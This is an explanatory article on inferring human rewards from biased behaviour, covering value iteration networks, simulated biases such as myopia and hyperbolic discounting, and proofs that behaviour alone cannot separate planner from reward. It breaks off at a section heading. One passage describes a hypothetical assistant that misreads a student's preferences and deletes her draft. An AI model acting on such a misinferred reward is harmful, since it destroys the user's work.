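# Differentiable Planners as Learned Models of Human Suboptimality in Reward Inference

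## Reward inference and its assumption about how people plan

Reward inference uses a person's behavior to work out what they want. Given a record of a person, called the demonstrator, driving, shopping or walking through a building, a program estimates a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how much the demonstrator wants to be in it. Every method of this kind also needs a model of how the demonstrator's wants lead to actions. The usual model is that people plan optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. People do neither, and a wrong model can produce a wrong reward function even from perfect data.

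A differentiable planner can also supply the missing model. It is a neural network that takes a task description and a reward function and outputs the actions a person would choose. Researchers can train it by gradient descent to copy someone's planning, including their recurring errors, and then use gradient descent again to find the reward function that makes the network reproduce that person's actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019).

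### Tasks, policies and values

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a planning horizon H, the number of steps that count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Shah and colleagues group the states, actions, transitions and horizon into a world model w, which the observer knows. The observer must infer the reward function r. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the observer sees either the policy or samples from it.

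To plan well, a decision maker has to count later rewards as well as immediate ones. The Bellman equation does the bookkeeping:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The equation sets it equal to the current reward plus γ times the average value of the best next action, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state.

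The equation has Q on both sides, so it doesn't give Q directly. Value iteration solves it by starting with a guess for Q, such as zero everywhere, computing the right-hand side from that guess, and repeating with the result as the new guess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both the economic and the machine-learning work on the subject, calls this procedure successive approximations. It converges from any starting guess because each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Convergence is slow when γ is close to 1, and each sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² arithmetic operations, which is a lot of computation when there are many states.

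### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. In its Bayesian form the observer begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it on the observed choices:

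P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, r)

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Some users of these methods only want a machine that imitates the demonstrator, so a wrong reward function does no harm as long as the imitation is good. The rest of this subject concerns people who want to learn the preferences themselves, usually so that a machine can act on them in new places or do better than the demonstrator did. For them, the result depends crucially on the last factor in the formula, P(a | s, r), which is the probability that a person in state s takes action a if their reward function is r.

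One answer is that the person plans optimally. Then the probability is zero for any action that falls short of the best, and a single slip rules out the true reward function. The Boltzmann-rational model, also called noisily rational, is more forgiving:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Better actions are more likely, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The constant β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach optimality. Economists arrived at nearly the same formula by assuming that each option carries an extra payoff that the chooser can see and the observer cannot, so a perfectly deliberate choice looks random to the observer.

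In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate list these two models and causal entropy maximisation, a close relative of the second, as the most common in the literature. They consider all three too simple to capture the real relation between human preferences and human behaviour.

A planner is a function D that takes a world model and a reward function and returns the demonstrator's policy, π = D(w, r). The optimal planner is one such function, and the Boltzmann-rational planners are a family of them, one for each β. The definition doesn't require a planner to plan well. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Shah calls the planner a "planning module", in scare quotes, and places all of the person's biases inside it. These can include mistaken beliefs about the world, in which case the planner takes in the true world model, distorts it, and plans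 within the distorted version.

Random errors are independent from one day to the next, so over enough days they average out and the person's usual choice becomes clear. A systematic bias pushes in the same direction each time, so the usual choice is itself the mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. In the interview with Filan, Shah explains that to get such a person right, a Boltzmann model would have to assume that they take the bad action by chance every time the situation arises. Under the model, it is much more likely that the person likes the bad action.

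### A short-sighted person in a corridor

A small example shows the size of the error. A person stands at cell 2 in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Every step that ends in cell 0 gives a reward of 1, every step that ends in cell 6 gives 10, and all other steps give nothing. The person can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves them where they are. Rewards are not discounted. The person plans only three steps ahead, takes the first step of the best plan, and then plans again.

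Value iteration, started from zero, gives the most that a person could collect from each cell in one step, two steps and so on:

| Steps ahead | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Value spreads from the cells with rewards by one cell per sweep. After three sweeps, no value from cell 6 has reached cell 2, so the person compares 2 for going left with 0 for going right, and goes left. At cell 0 they stay put, because the larger reward is now even further away. If they had planned four steps ahead instead of three, they would have gone right from cell 2, because going left would have been worth 3 and going right 10.

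An observer knows the layout but not the payments, and assumes that the person plans twenty steps ahead. If the left end pays a and the right end pays b, both positive, then over twenty steps walking left and staying there earns 19a, and walking right and staying there earns 17b. Someone planning that far ahead goes left only if 19a is at least 17b. After seeing the person go left, the observer therefore concludes that cell 0 is worth at least about nine tenths as much as cell 6, when it is actually worth one tenth as much.

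A noise model softens the conclusion for a single observation, because it allows for mistakes. Suppose the observer considers two equally likely possibilities, the true payments (1 on the left, 10 on the right) and the same payments swapped, and models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.05 and a horizon of twenty. Under the true payments, starting to the right is worth 170 and starting to the left is worth 150, since the person could still turn back. With the payments swapped, left is worth 190 and right 170. The gap is 20 either way, so a first step to the left has probability 0.73 under the swapped payments and 0.27 under the true ones. Seeing that step once multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by only about 2.7.

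But let the person start from cell 2 on ten mornings and go left on all ten. The factors multiply, and the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis are now about 22,000 to 1. The noise model treats each morning's error as a fresh accident, and ten identical accidents in a row are hard to believe. Letting the observer estimate β as well makes matters no better. A person choosing at random would go left ten times running about once in a thousand tries, whereas a very reliable person with the swapped payments would do it every time. **More data of the same kind only makes the observer surer of the wrong answer.**

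An observer who knows that the person looks three steps ahead and makes no random mistakes concludes much less. From cell 2, going right reaches no reward within three steps, whatever the value of b. Going left therefore shows that the person likes cell 0 but gives no information about cell 6, and the odds between the two hypotheses stay even however many mornings the observer watches. To learn about b, this observer should watch the person start from cell 3, which is three steps from either end. There the person compares a with b and goes right, so one observation shows which is larger.

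The observer with the twenty-step model can also fit the new observation, but only by inferring that b lies between a and 1.12a, which makes the two ends of the corridor worth almost the same. This fits both choices perfectly, so the observer cannot tell from the fit that the true ratio is ten to one.

The corridor is contrived, but an essay by Steinhardt and Evans on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning shows much the same pattern in ordinary procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, cares about the result, and leaves it until the last day. They ran Bayesian inference on her choices with a model of an optimal planner plus an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, this model gave a very high probability that the task mattered less to Alice than the bother of doing it. A second model, which allowed for a bias towards the present, never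 gave that conclusion such a high probability. When Alice finally did the work, only heavy noise could explain the whole sequence under the first model, so its estimate returned to roughly where it had started and the observer had learned almost nothing from nine days of observation.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a range of biased demonstrators and ran exact Bayesian inference on their behaviour. Treating a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy could leave the observer worse off than keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of bias, even with its strength somewhat wrong, worked better than assuming noise.

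They also found, more surprisingly, that biased behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour when the observer had the right model. In their motorway example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, which reveals it. In their small random tasks, every bias they tried except one modelled on loss aversion had some setting at which an observer with the correct model learned more than from a perfectly rational demonstrator. A good model of the planner can therefore help an observer learn more from biased behaviour, as well as avoid errors.

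### Five simulated biases

Testing whether a network can learn a planner requires demonstrators whose biases and rewards are both known. Nobody has access to real people's true reward functions, so Shah and colleagues wrote five biased planners, each a modification of value iteration, and used them as demonstrators in gridworlds. A gridworld is a grid of square cells, some with positive rewards and some with negative ones. The demonstrator can move in the four compass directions or stay still, and each move has some chance of sending it sideways instead.

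Two of the five planners discount the future hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of the usual exponential weight γ^t. The hyperbolic weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so preferences can change merely because time has passed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has reward −1, exercising at the next step has reward −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has reward 30. With k = 1, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, compared with 0 for going home, so the person buys the membership. The remaining plan is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising. Exponential discounting is the only kind that can never produce such a reversal.

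A hyperbolic discounter's behavior depends on whether they foresee the reversal in their preferences. A naive one assumes that their later self will weigh things as they do now, while a sophisticated one predicts the later self correctly and plans around it. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a walk to a vegetarian cafe. The naive walker takes the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up there instead. The sophisticated walker takes a detour to avoid the shop. In the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, the naive demonstrator sets out for a large reward, comes close to a smaller one on the way, and stays there. The sophisticated demonstrator takes a longer and more dangerous path around the smaller reward.

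The person in the corridor is a myopic demonstrator, one whose planning horizon is shorter than the task. In a gridworld, a myopic demonstrator goes straight to nearby rewards and ignores the largest one if it lies beyond the horizon. Chan and colleagues modeled this both by stopping value iteration after a fixed number of sweeps, which gives rewards past the horizon no value, and by lowering the discount factor γ, which makes the value of rewards fall gradually with distance. For the version with a lowered discount factor, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) derives an upper bound on the expected error in the inferred reward that grows linearly with the strength of the bias, which is somewhat reassuring when the bias is mild.

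The remaining two planners misjudge how likely their moves are to succeed. An overconfident demonstrator overestimates the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and an underconfident one underestimates it. One way to model this, which Chan and colleagues use for the illusion of control, is to raise each transition probability to a power n and rescale the results to sum to one. If a move succeeds 80 percent of the time and slips to either side 10 percent of the time each, the planner assumes a success rate of 97 percent with n = 2 and 59 percent with n = ½. In a gridworld with a patch of heavy penalties, the overconfident demonstrator takes the shortest path along the patch's edge and risks slipping in, while the underconfident one takes a long detour to avoid a danger it would probably never have met.

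### Learning the planner instead

Shah and colleagues use their five planners as illustrations, and they expect real people to depart from optimality in ways nobody has yet described. If people had only these five biases, there would be little reason to train a network, because one could write down each planner by hand and work out which of them fits, as Evans and colleagues do for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

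The list leaves out some biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies drivers who notice some objects on the road and overlook others, a bias distinct from short-sightedness and from misjudging the odds. Another is the planning fallacy. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after a run of late nights. An observer whose model accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that acts on this conclusion and deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

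In an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, Paul Christiano doubts that writing down everything that separates humans from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. But he also thinks a machine needs a model of human mistakes to do better than its demonstrator, because that model specifies which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard.

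The proposal is therefore to train a neural network to stand in for D, instead of choosing D in advance, using the demonstrator's behaviour across many tasks, and then to infer the rewards through the trained network. Behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward, so the proposal needs some further assumption about the demonstrator. It also needs a network built so that it can plan and can reproduce the particular way a given person plans badly.

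## How a value iteration network can represent a biased planner

On a grid, one sweep of value iteration consists of two operations that image-recognition networks also perform. Tamar, Wu and colleagues used this observation to build a planning network in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), and Shah and colleagues later trained that network to imitate biased demonstrators.

A value iteration network (VIN) repeats two operations in a loop, a convolution and a maximum, with weights chosen by gradient descent. The convolution slides a small table of weights, the kernel, over an image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. If each pixel holds the value of a cell in the grid, and the weights are the chances of ending up in each neighbouring cell, then the weighted sum is the average value of the next state, which is the sum in the Bellman equation. The maximum then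 picks the best action.

### From a map to an action

The input is a map, which in the 2016 experiments had two layers, one marking the obstacles and one marking the goal. Shah and colleagues feed in the world model and a whole reward function instead. A few ordinary convolutional layers turn the input into one number per cell, the proxy reward R̄. R̄ can differ from the true reward as long as it leads to the right actions when the rest of the network plans with it.

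The loop then computes, for every cell s and action a,

Q_a(s) = Σ_δ [ W^R_a(δ) R̄(s + δ) + W^V_a(δ) V(s + δ) ]

V(s) = max_a Q_a(s)

where δ runs over the nine cells of the 3×3 square centred on s. Each action has its own channel, meaning its own pair of kernels: W^R for rewards and W^V for values. V starts at zero everywhere. After each pass the network puts the new V back beside R̄ and runs the same step again with the same weights, K times in all. Finally it looks up the Q values at the cell where the demonstrator stands, and a last layer turns them into a probability for each action.

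| Part of the network | Counterpart in value iteration | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that produce the proxy reward | The reward r | Training |
| Value kernel of each action | γ times the transition probabilities | Training |
| Maximum over channels | The maximum over next actions | Fixed by the design |
| Number of repetitions K | The number of sweeps | The researcher, before training |
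| Readout | Choosing an action from its Q values | Training |

Every step in the network has a gradient (at the maximum, it passes through the action with the highest value). Researchers can therefore compare the network's output with the demonstrator's actions and use backpropagation to adjust either the weights or the reward function given as input.

### One update by hand

Take a single cell and the action "right". The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the person stays put. The discount factor is 0.9, the next cell is worth 10, the present one is worth 0, and the move itself earns nothing. The Bellman equation gives

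0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2

In the network, the value kernel for "right" has weights of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the right-hand neighbour, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on the cell itself, and zero on the other seven cells. It also outputs 7.2.

Now suppose the demonstrator believes the move succeeds 95 percent of the time. This belief changes only the two weights, making one too large (0.855) and the other too small (0.045), so moving right seems to be worth 8.55. If a safe detour is worth 8, the overconfident planner moves right even though an accurate one would take the detour.

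Training can find these weights from behaviour. Suppose the network starts with a weight of 0.72 and predicts the detour, but the demonstrator keeps moving right. The derivative of Q with respect to the weight is the neighbour's value, 10, so a training step that makes "right" more probable also raises the weight. The network uses the same kernel for every cell and every repetition, so what it learns about overconfidence in one part of a map also applies to the rest of that map and to other maps, which makes it well suited to learning a systematic bias.

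A trained VIN may copy a person's overconfidence without anyone being able to identify it in the weights, because training doesn't force the weights to behave like probabilities. If it did, the sum of the two weights would measure patience, and the split between them would measure confidence. The weights would add up to 0.9 for both the accurate and the overconfident planner, while a less patient planner with a discount factor of 0.8 and accurate beliefs would have weights of 0.64 and 0.16. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, add that rewards and values pass through separate kernels, which can imply quite different movements, so the weights lose their physical meaning.

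### Planning on maps it has not seen

In 2016 the open question was whether a network could learn to plan at all. Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids with obstacles, computed seven shortest paths on each, and trained the VIN to imitate them. For comparison they trained two reactive networks, which go from the picture of the map to an action without a planning loop. One was a standard convolutional network with five convolutional layers. The other was fully convolutional, and its first filter spanned the whole map. On new maps, the networks reached the goal without hitting an obstacle this often:

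| Grid | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

Sharing weights across repetitions contributed to this. When each repetition had its own weights, success on the 16×16 grids fell from 99.3 to 95.6 percent, and it fell further with less training data.

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network predicted single actions slightly better than the VIN, with 9 percent wrong against 11 percent, but it still failed on almost a quarter of its trips. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route. A network's accuracy on single actions is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned how someone plans, which matters when the network is used to infer rewards.

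All of these demonstrations came from an optimal planner, so the results concern only good planning. Even then, VINs were hard to train reliably. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto et al., 2018) found that a VIN's performance could swing between high and low from one pass through the data to the next, and that it depended on the random seed.

### Which biases fit

Chan and colleagues sort biases by the part of the Bellman update they change. Since the parts of a VIN correspond to parts of the same update, their scheme also helps check which biases the network can represent.

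Random noise is the easiest bias for a VIN to represent. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses actions by a softmax over Q values, and the VIN's readout is also a softmax, with its weights playing the role of β. The noisy demonstrators of Shah and colleagues fit this form because they plan first and add noise only when they act. Chan and colleagues also add noise to the planning by replacing the maximum with an average weighted toward higher-value actions, so the simulated person expects to make random errors later too. A VIN takes a hard maximum at each planning step, so it can only approximate this person.

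The kernels can represent overconfidence and underconfidence, as in the worked example. Optimism is harder to represent because an optimist inflates the probability of whichever outcome is best, and a kernel's weights are fixed before that outcome is determined. Extra channels help: with one channel per outcome, a VIN can exactly compute the values of an extreme optimist, who counts on the best possible outcome of every move, because the maximum over channels selects that outcome. Extreme pessimism would require a minimum operation, which the network lacks.

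Loss aversion changes the reward before any planning happens, so it belongs in the layers that produce the proxy reward. Those layers need a nonlinear step, because no weighted sum can double losses while leaving gains unchanged.

Short-sightedness depends on K. With a 3×3 kernel, values travel one cell per repetition, as in the corridor with two rewards, so a goal L steps away can't affect the action until the loop has run about L times. Tamar and colleagues therefore set K to 10, 20 and 36 for their three grid sizes. Lee and colleagues varied K on 15×15 mazes with moves in the four compass directions. The VIN found a shortest path from 56 percent of the cells with K = 5, 79 percent with K = 10 and 93 percent with K = 20. At K = 30 the figure dropped to 71 percent, presumably because a longer loop is harder to train. A 5×5 kernel, which carries values two cells per repetition, reached 88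 percent with K = 5.

Shah and colleagues repeated the loop 10 times on 14×14 grids, where opposite corners are 26 moves apart even without walls. Each layer before the loop extends the network's reach by about one cell. The network's structure therefore made it somewhat short-sighted, regardless of which demonstrator it imitated. During reward inference, a demonstrator's move towards a reward beyond the network's reach also provides no evidence about that reward, because the gradient there is zero.

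The opposite mismatch, a K larger than the person's horizon, is a subtler problem because the network can fit all the training data and still learn a different bias from the person's. The person in the corridor looked three steps ahead, and a VIN with K = 3 would copy them exactly, apart from what happens at the end walls. But gradient descent cannot change K. If the researcher has set it to 20, training must imitate the short horizon in some other way, such as shrinking the kernel weights until distant rewards fade. With a discount factor of 0.3, the network matches the person's choice in every cell. From cell 2, for example, the reward of 10 is two steps further away than the reward of 1, so it counts for 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, and the network goes left like the person. But if the reward at the right end were 1,000, the person would still go left from cell 2, while the network would go right.

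Hyperbolic discounting fits a VIN worst. With k = 1, the weight of a reward is multiplied by 1/2 over the first step of delay, then by 2/3, then by 3/4. A VIN applies the same kernel in every repetition, so it discounts by the same factor each time. It also cannot count the repetitions, because, as Lee and colleagues observe, it carries essentially one number per cell from one repetition to the next.

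Chan and colleagues use an update that needs no count:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × (r + V(s′)) / (1 + k V(s′))

Here the discount depends on the size of the value. With r = 0, the fraction flattens out as V(s′) grows, but the maximum of weighted sums can only get steeper. One pass of a VIN therefore can't reproduce this curve exactly.

The sophisticated discounter is even harder to represent because the network has room for only one number per cell, and planning around one's later self requires two. One determines how the later self will rank the options, and the other is how much the option it picks is worth from today's point of view.

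The network could still imitate a biased planner closely. In many cells the biased and unbiased planners make the same move, and the network's spare channels and front layers give training some freedom to fit the cells where they differ. When Filan asked which biases the network could express, Shah found it hard to say, but guessed that it could not compute them exactly and would get "very, very close".

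### Walls, and what else the proxy reward can hide

In true value iteration, a wall changes the transition probabilities of the cells beside it, because a move into the wall leaves the person where they were. A VIN uses the same kernel everywhere, so it cannot represent this. Tamar and colleagues noticed the problem and found that the proxy reward compensated for it. After training, this reward was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The planner's model still allows moves through walls, but the negative reward discourages them.

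The penalty for entering a wall has to be the right size, because if it is too small, the network can plan routes through walls. Suppose a person stands in front of a wall one cell thick, with a goal worth 10 right behind it, a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 5. Going through the wall is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. A detour of nine moves is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.3, so the network correctly plans to go around. A detour of ten moves is worth only about 3.9, so the network plans to go through the wall.

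*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) reports this difficulty on maps larger than those used in training. The learned collision penalty is large enough for the detours in the training maps, but larger maps have longer detours, for which it can be too small. The penalty can also be too small on maps of the training size. Ishida and Henriques trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6 percent of cells it scored at least one collision as high as or higher than a valid move.

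The network can also encode a bias in its proxy reward. Suppose an underconfident demonstrator is walking along the edge of a cell with a penalty of 10. Each step has a 10 percent chance of slipping into the cell, so the expected penalty is 1 per step, but the demonstrator thinks the chance is about 20 percent and expects a penalty of about 2. The network can represent this error most directly in the kernel, but its front layers are also convolutions and can just as easily add a penalty of 1 to the neighbouring cells while the kernel stays accurate. Either way, the network plans paths that stay farther from the penalty cell.

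In reward inference, researchers infer the reward at the network's input, before any layer distorts it, so a bias can sit anywhere in the network as long as the whole network turns true rewards into the person's actions. The network must also imitate the person on maps unlike the training maps, and the example of the walls suggests that errors encoded in the proxy reward may not carry over well. The proxy reward is also assigned to cells rather than to moves between them. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out that the network therefore has no direct way to penalise one particular step between two cells. It would be difficult, for example, to model somebody who minds climbing a staircase but not walking down it.

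In the interview with Filan, Shah recalls being puzzled early on that the network learned even optimal planning badly. Shah tried to work out by hand which weights would make it perform value iteration and found that no weights in that architecture could. Adding one convolutional layer to the part that produces the proxy reward made value iteration possible, and the trained network also improved a lot.

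Filan wondered why Shah trained the network at all, since the weights for optimal planning could be set by hand. Shah's hand-set version found the best action but gave doubtful Q values, such as 3.3 for the best move and 3.25 for another. If the readout exponentiates these values without rescaling them, it splits the probability between the two moves 51 to 49, which is a terrible prediction for a demonstrator who always takes the better one. Shah also thought that 10 iterations were too few for exactly optimal planning. The network therefore had errors even before it was trained on any biased behaviour, and these hurt its results in the later comparison with exact planners.

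Other differentiable planners remove some of these restrictions. Nardelli and colleagues replace the shared kernel with a number for each cell that controls how much value passes through it, which is close to zero for a wall. Ishida and Henriques keep the kernel but add a prediction of which moves are possible from each cell, which cuts their 24.6 percent figure to 1.6 percent. Lee and colleagues replace the maximum with an LSTM, a standard memory unit that stores many numbers per cell and so might be able to represent a hyperbolic discounter. Shah and colleagues mention universal planning networks and MCTSnets, which learn to search, as further options. Much deeper VINs came later.

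### When the mistake is in the person's picture of the world

Filan's more basic objection was that the set-up gives the planner a true world model and puts the bias in the planning, whereas many of the errors psychologists describe are false beliefs about the world. The graduate student who misjudged how long the paper would take, for example, may have planned sensibly from a wrong estimate.

Shah replied that planning errors were the kind Shah had some idea how to handle, and that the planner can contain the false beliefs too. Shah then corrected the second point. In the experiments, moves had the same chances of success on every grid, so the network learned one fixed set of distorted probabilities rather than a rule for distorting the true ones.

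A VIN trained in one environment can stop matching a biased planner when the transition probabilities change. The overconfident planner described by Chan and colleagues treats an 80 percent chance of success as 97 percent. On slippery ground, where moves succeed only half the time, it would expect a 67 percent chance of success. A VIN trained where moves succeed 80 percent of the time would still plan with 97 percent on the slippery ground.

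Some false beliefs concern particular things in the scene. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and two patches of ice, where the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. An attentive driver steers around both patches, while one with a strong tendency to ignore ice crosses them and risks hitting a parked car. A VIN could probably imitate either driver, because the ice is on its input map and its front layers can learn to turn the ice into a penalty or ignore it.

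A driver with a moderate tendency crosses the first patch and avoids the second. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, drivers are more likely to notice an object if overlooking it would make their plan much worse, so what they notice depends on the outcome of planning. The front layers of a VIN run once, before any planning. They could learn that ice beside a parked car deserves attention, but they can't in general compute how bad a slip would be.

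People also learn as they go. A walker who doesn't know that a street is closed sets off down it and turns back at the barrier. A VIN given the true map plans around the closure from the start, so the walker's route looks like a preference for dead ends. Ishida and Henriques dealt with a similar problem for robots by giving the network only what the robot had seen so far and replanning after every step. The same could work for a human demonstrator if the observer knows what that person has seen.

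## Why behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward

Even if a network could represent any person's planning exactly, whatever their horizon or way of discounting, an observer would need the person's rewards to train it and the trained planner to infer those rewards. The observer has only behaviour, which depends on both. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour can show how much of it comes from the planner and how much from the reward.

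### The theorem and its premises

In this argument, a person is represented by a reward function r and a planner D, which can be any function from reward functions to policies. The observer knows the person's complete policy π and has a complete description of the environment, which is more than any real observer could have. Behaviour is the only evidence, so a pair (r, D) counts as compatible if D(r) = π.

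Let D′ be the planner that returns the person's policy π for every reward function r′. Since D′(r′) = π, every r′ is compatible with everything the person does, and the behaviour can't rule any of them out.

If the observer fixes the planner, behaviour becomes informative again, which is why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning gets anywhere. But for every planner that can produce π at all, there is some reward that makes it do so. An optimal planner and a short-sighted one can each fit the same person perfectly, with different rewards. In Bayesian terms, the observer needs

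P(π | r) = Σ_D P(π | r, D) P(D)

and the prior P(D) over planners has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They call the missing premises normative assumptions.

Inverse reinforcement learning already had a milder version of this problem, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the person plans optimally. Rawat and Rust list this among the challenges that economists and machine-learning researchers share. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the person prefers. The observer can remove much of the rest by watching an optimal planner in enough different environments, but this doesn't work when the planner is unknown.

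### Pairs that fit perfectly and mislead

The short-sighted person in the corridor goes left in cells 0 to 2 and right in cells 3 to 6. Each of the five planner-reward pairs below produces exactly this behaviour, and the first is the true pair.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine would do if it pursued this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks three steps ahead and picks the best plan | 1 at the left end, 10 at the right end | Take the person to the right end |
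| Ignores the reward and always returns the person's policy | Zero everywhere | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the person makes, 0 for any other | Copy the person |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the person makes, 0 for any other | Do the opposite of what the person does |
| Looks three steps ahead and picks the worst plan | −1 at the left end, −10 at the right end | Keep the person away from both ends |

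The last pair is the true planner and reward, both negated. For any planner D, define −D as the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then runs D. Then −D(−r) = D(r) = π, whatever the person's biases are. Someone who maximises r behaves exactly like someone who minimises −r with the same biases.

Two of these pairs attach rewards to moves, and Shah and colleagues allow rewards only on cells. This restriction doesn't help much. If cells 0 to 6 have the rewards 9, 8, 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4, and the planner steps towards whichever reachable cell has the higher reward, it makes every move the person makes. But a machine that planned properly with these rewards would take the person to the left end.

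Sometimes a sensible planner can explain the same behaviour under a reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and the only hand that beats it is a pair of tens, one of the 990 hands Bob could hold. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have concluded from his betting that he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, but Alice acts sensibly under either one, given what she believes.

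Regret, the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy, measures the damage from not knowing the sign. If all totals are counted under r, a machine's regret under r is the best possible total minus its own total, and its regret under −r is its own total minus the worst possible total. These add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, so at least one is half that difference or more. In the corridor, starting from cell 2 with twenty steps to go, the best total is 170 and the worst is 0, so whatever the machine does, it loses at least 85 under one of the two rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

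### More data, more tasks, simpler explanations

The theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so more data of the same kind can't help. Observing more tasks doesn't help either, because the planner that ignores rewards can be a lookup table with an entry for each environment, and a new environment only adds an entry. The sign flip doesn't need a table, because a planner that minimises −r behaves the same as one that maximises r in every environment.

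Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, and a lookup table hardly looks simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward, which takes only a short extra program of some length c:

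K(π) ≤ K(D, r) + c

Anyone who has the policy can build the pair that ignores rewards by adding "return this policy, whatever the reward" and a reward of zero, which is also short:

K(D_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

So this degenerate pair is at most 2c longer than any compatible pair, including the shortest. The same is true of the two degenerate pairs that use only immediate rewards, and negating a pair adds little more than two minus signs. Limiting the complexity of only one part makes the problem worse, because zero is the simplest reward function and "take the highest immediate reward" is about the simplest planner. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either. A rule that the two parts must be similarly complex would exclude the standard examples, but someone could still satisfy it by using one degenerate pair in half the states and another in the rest.

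This shows that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider sensible is much more complex, but their support for this is weaker. They point out, for example, that a sensible pair has to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That makes the sensible pair complicated, but it doesn't show that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. If human brains contain something like a planner and a reward, the sensible pair might be the shortest description of that behaviour.

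Even then, its lead would be small. Under the usual prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so a lead of ten bits would give odds of about a thousand to one. But program length depends on the programming language, and a different language could easily shift the comparison by more than ten bits. It would be reckless to let a machine's estimate of what people want depend on the choice of language.

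### Why a perfect prediction is not enough

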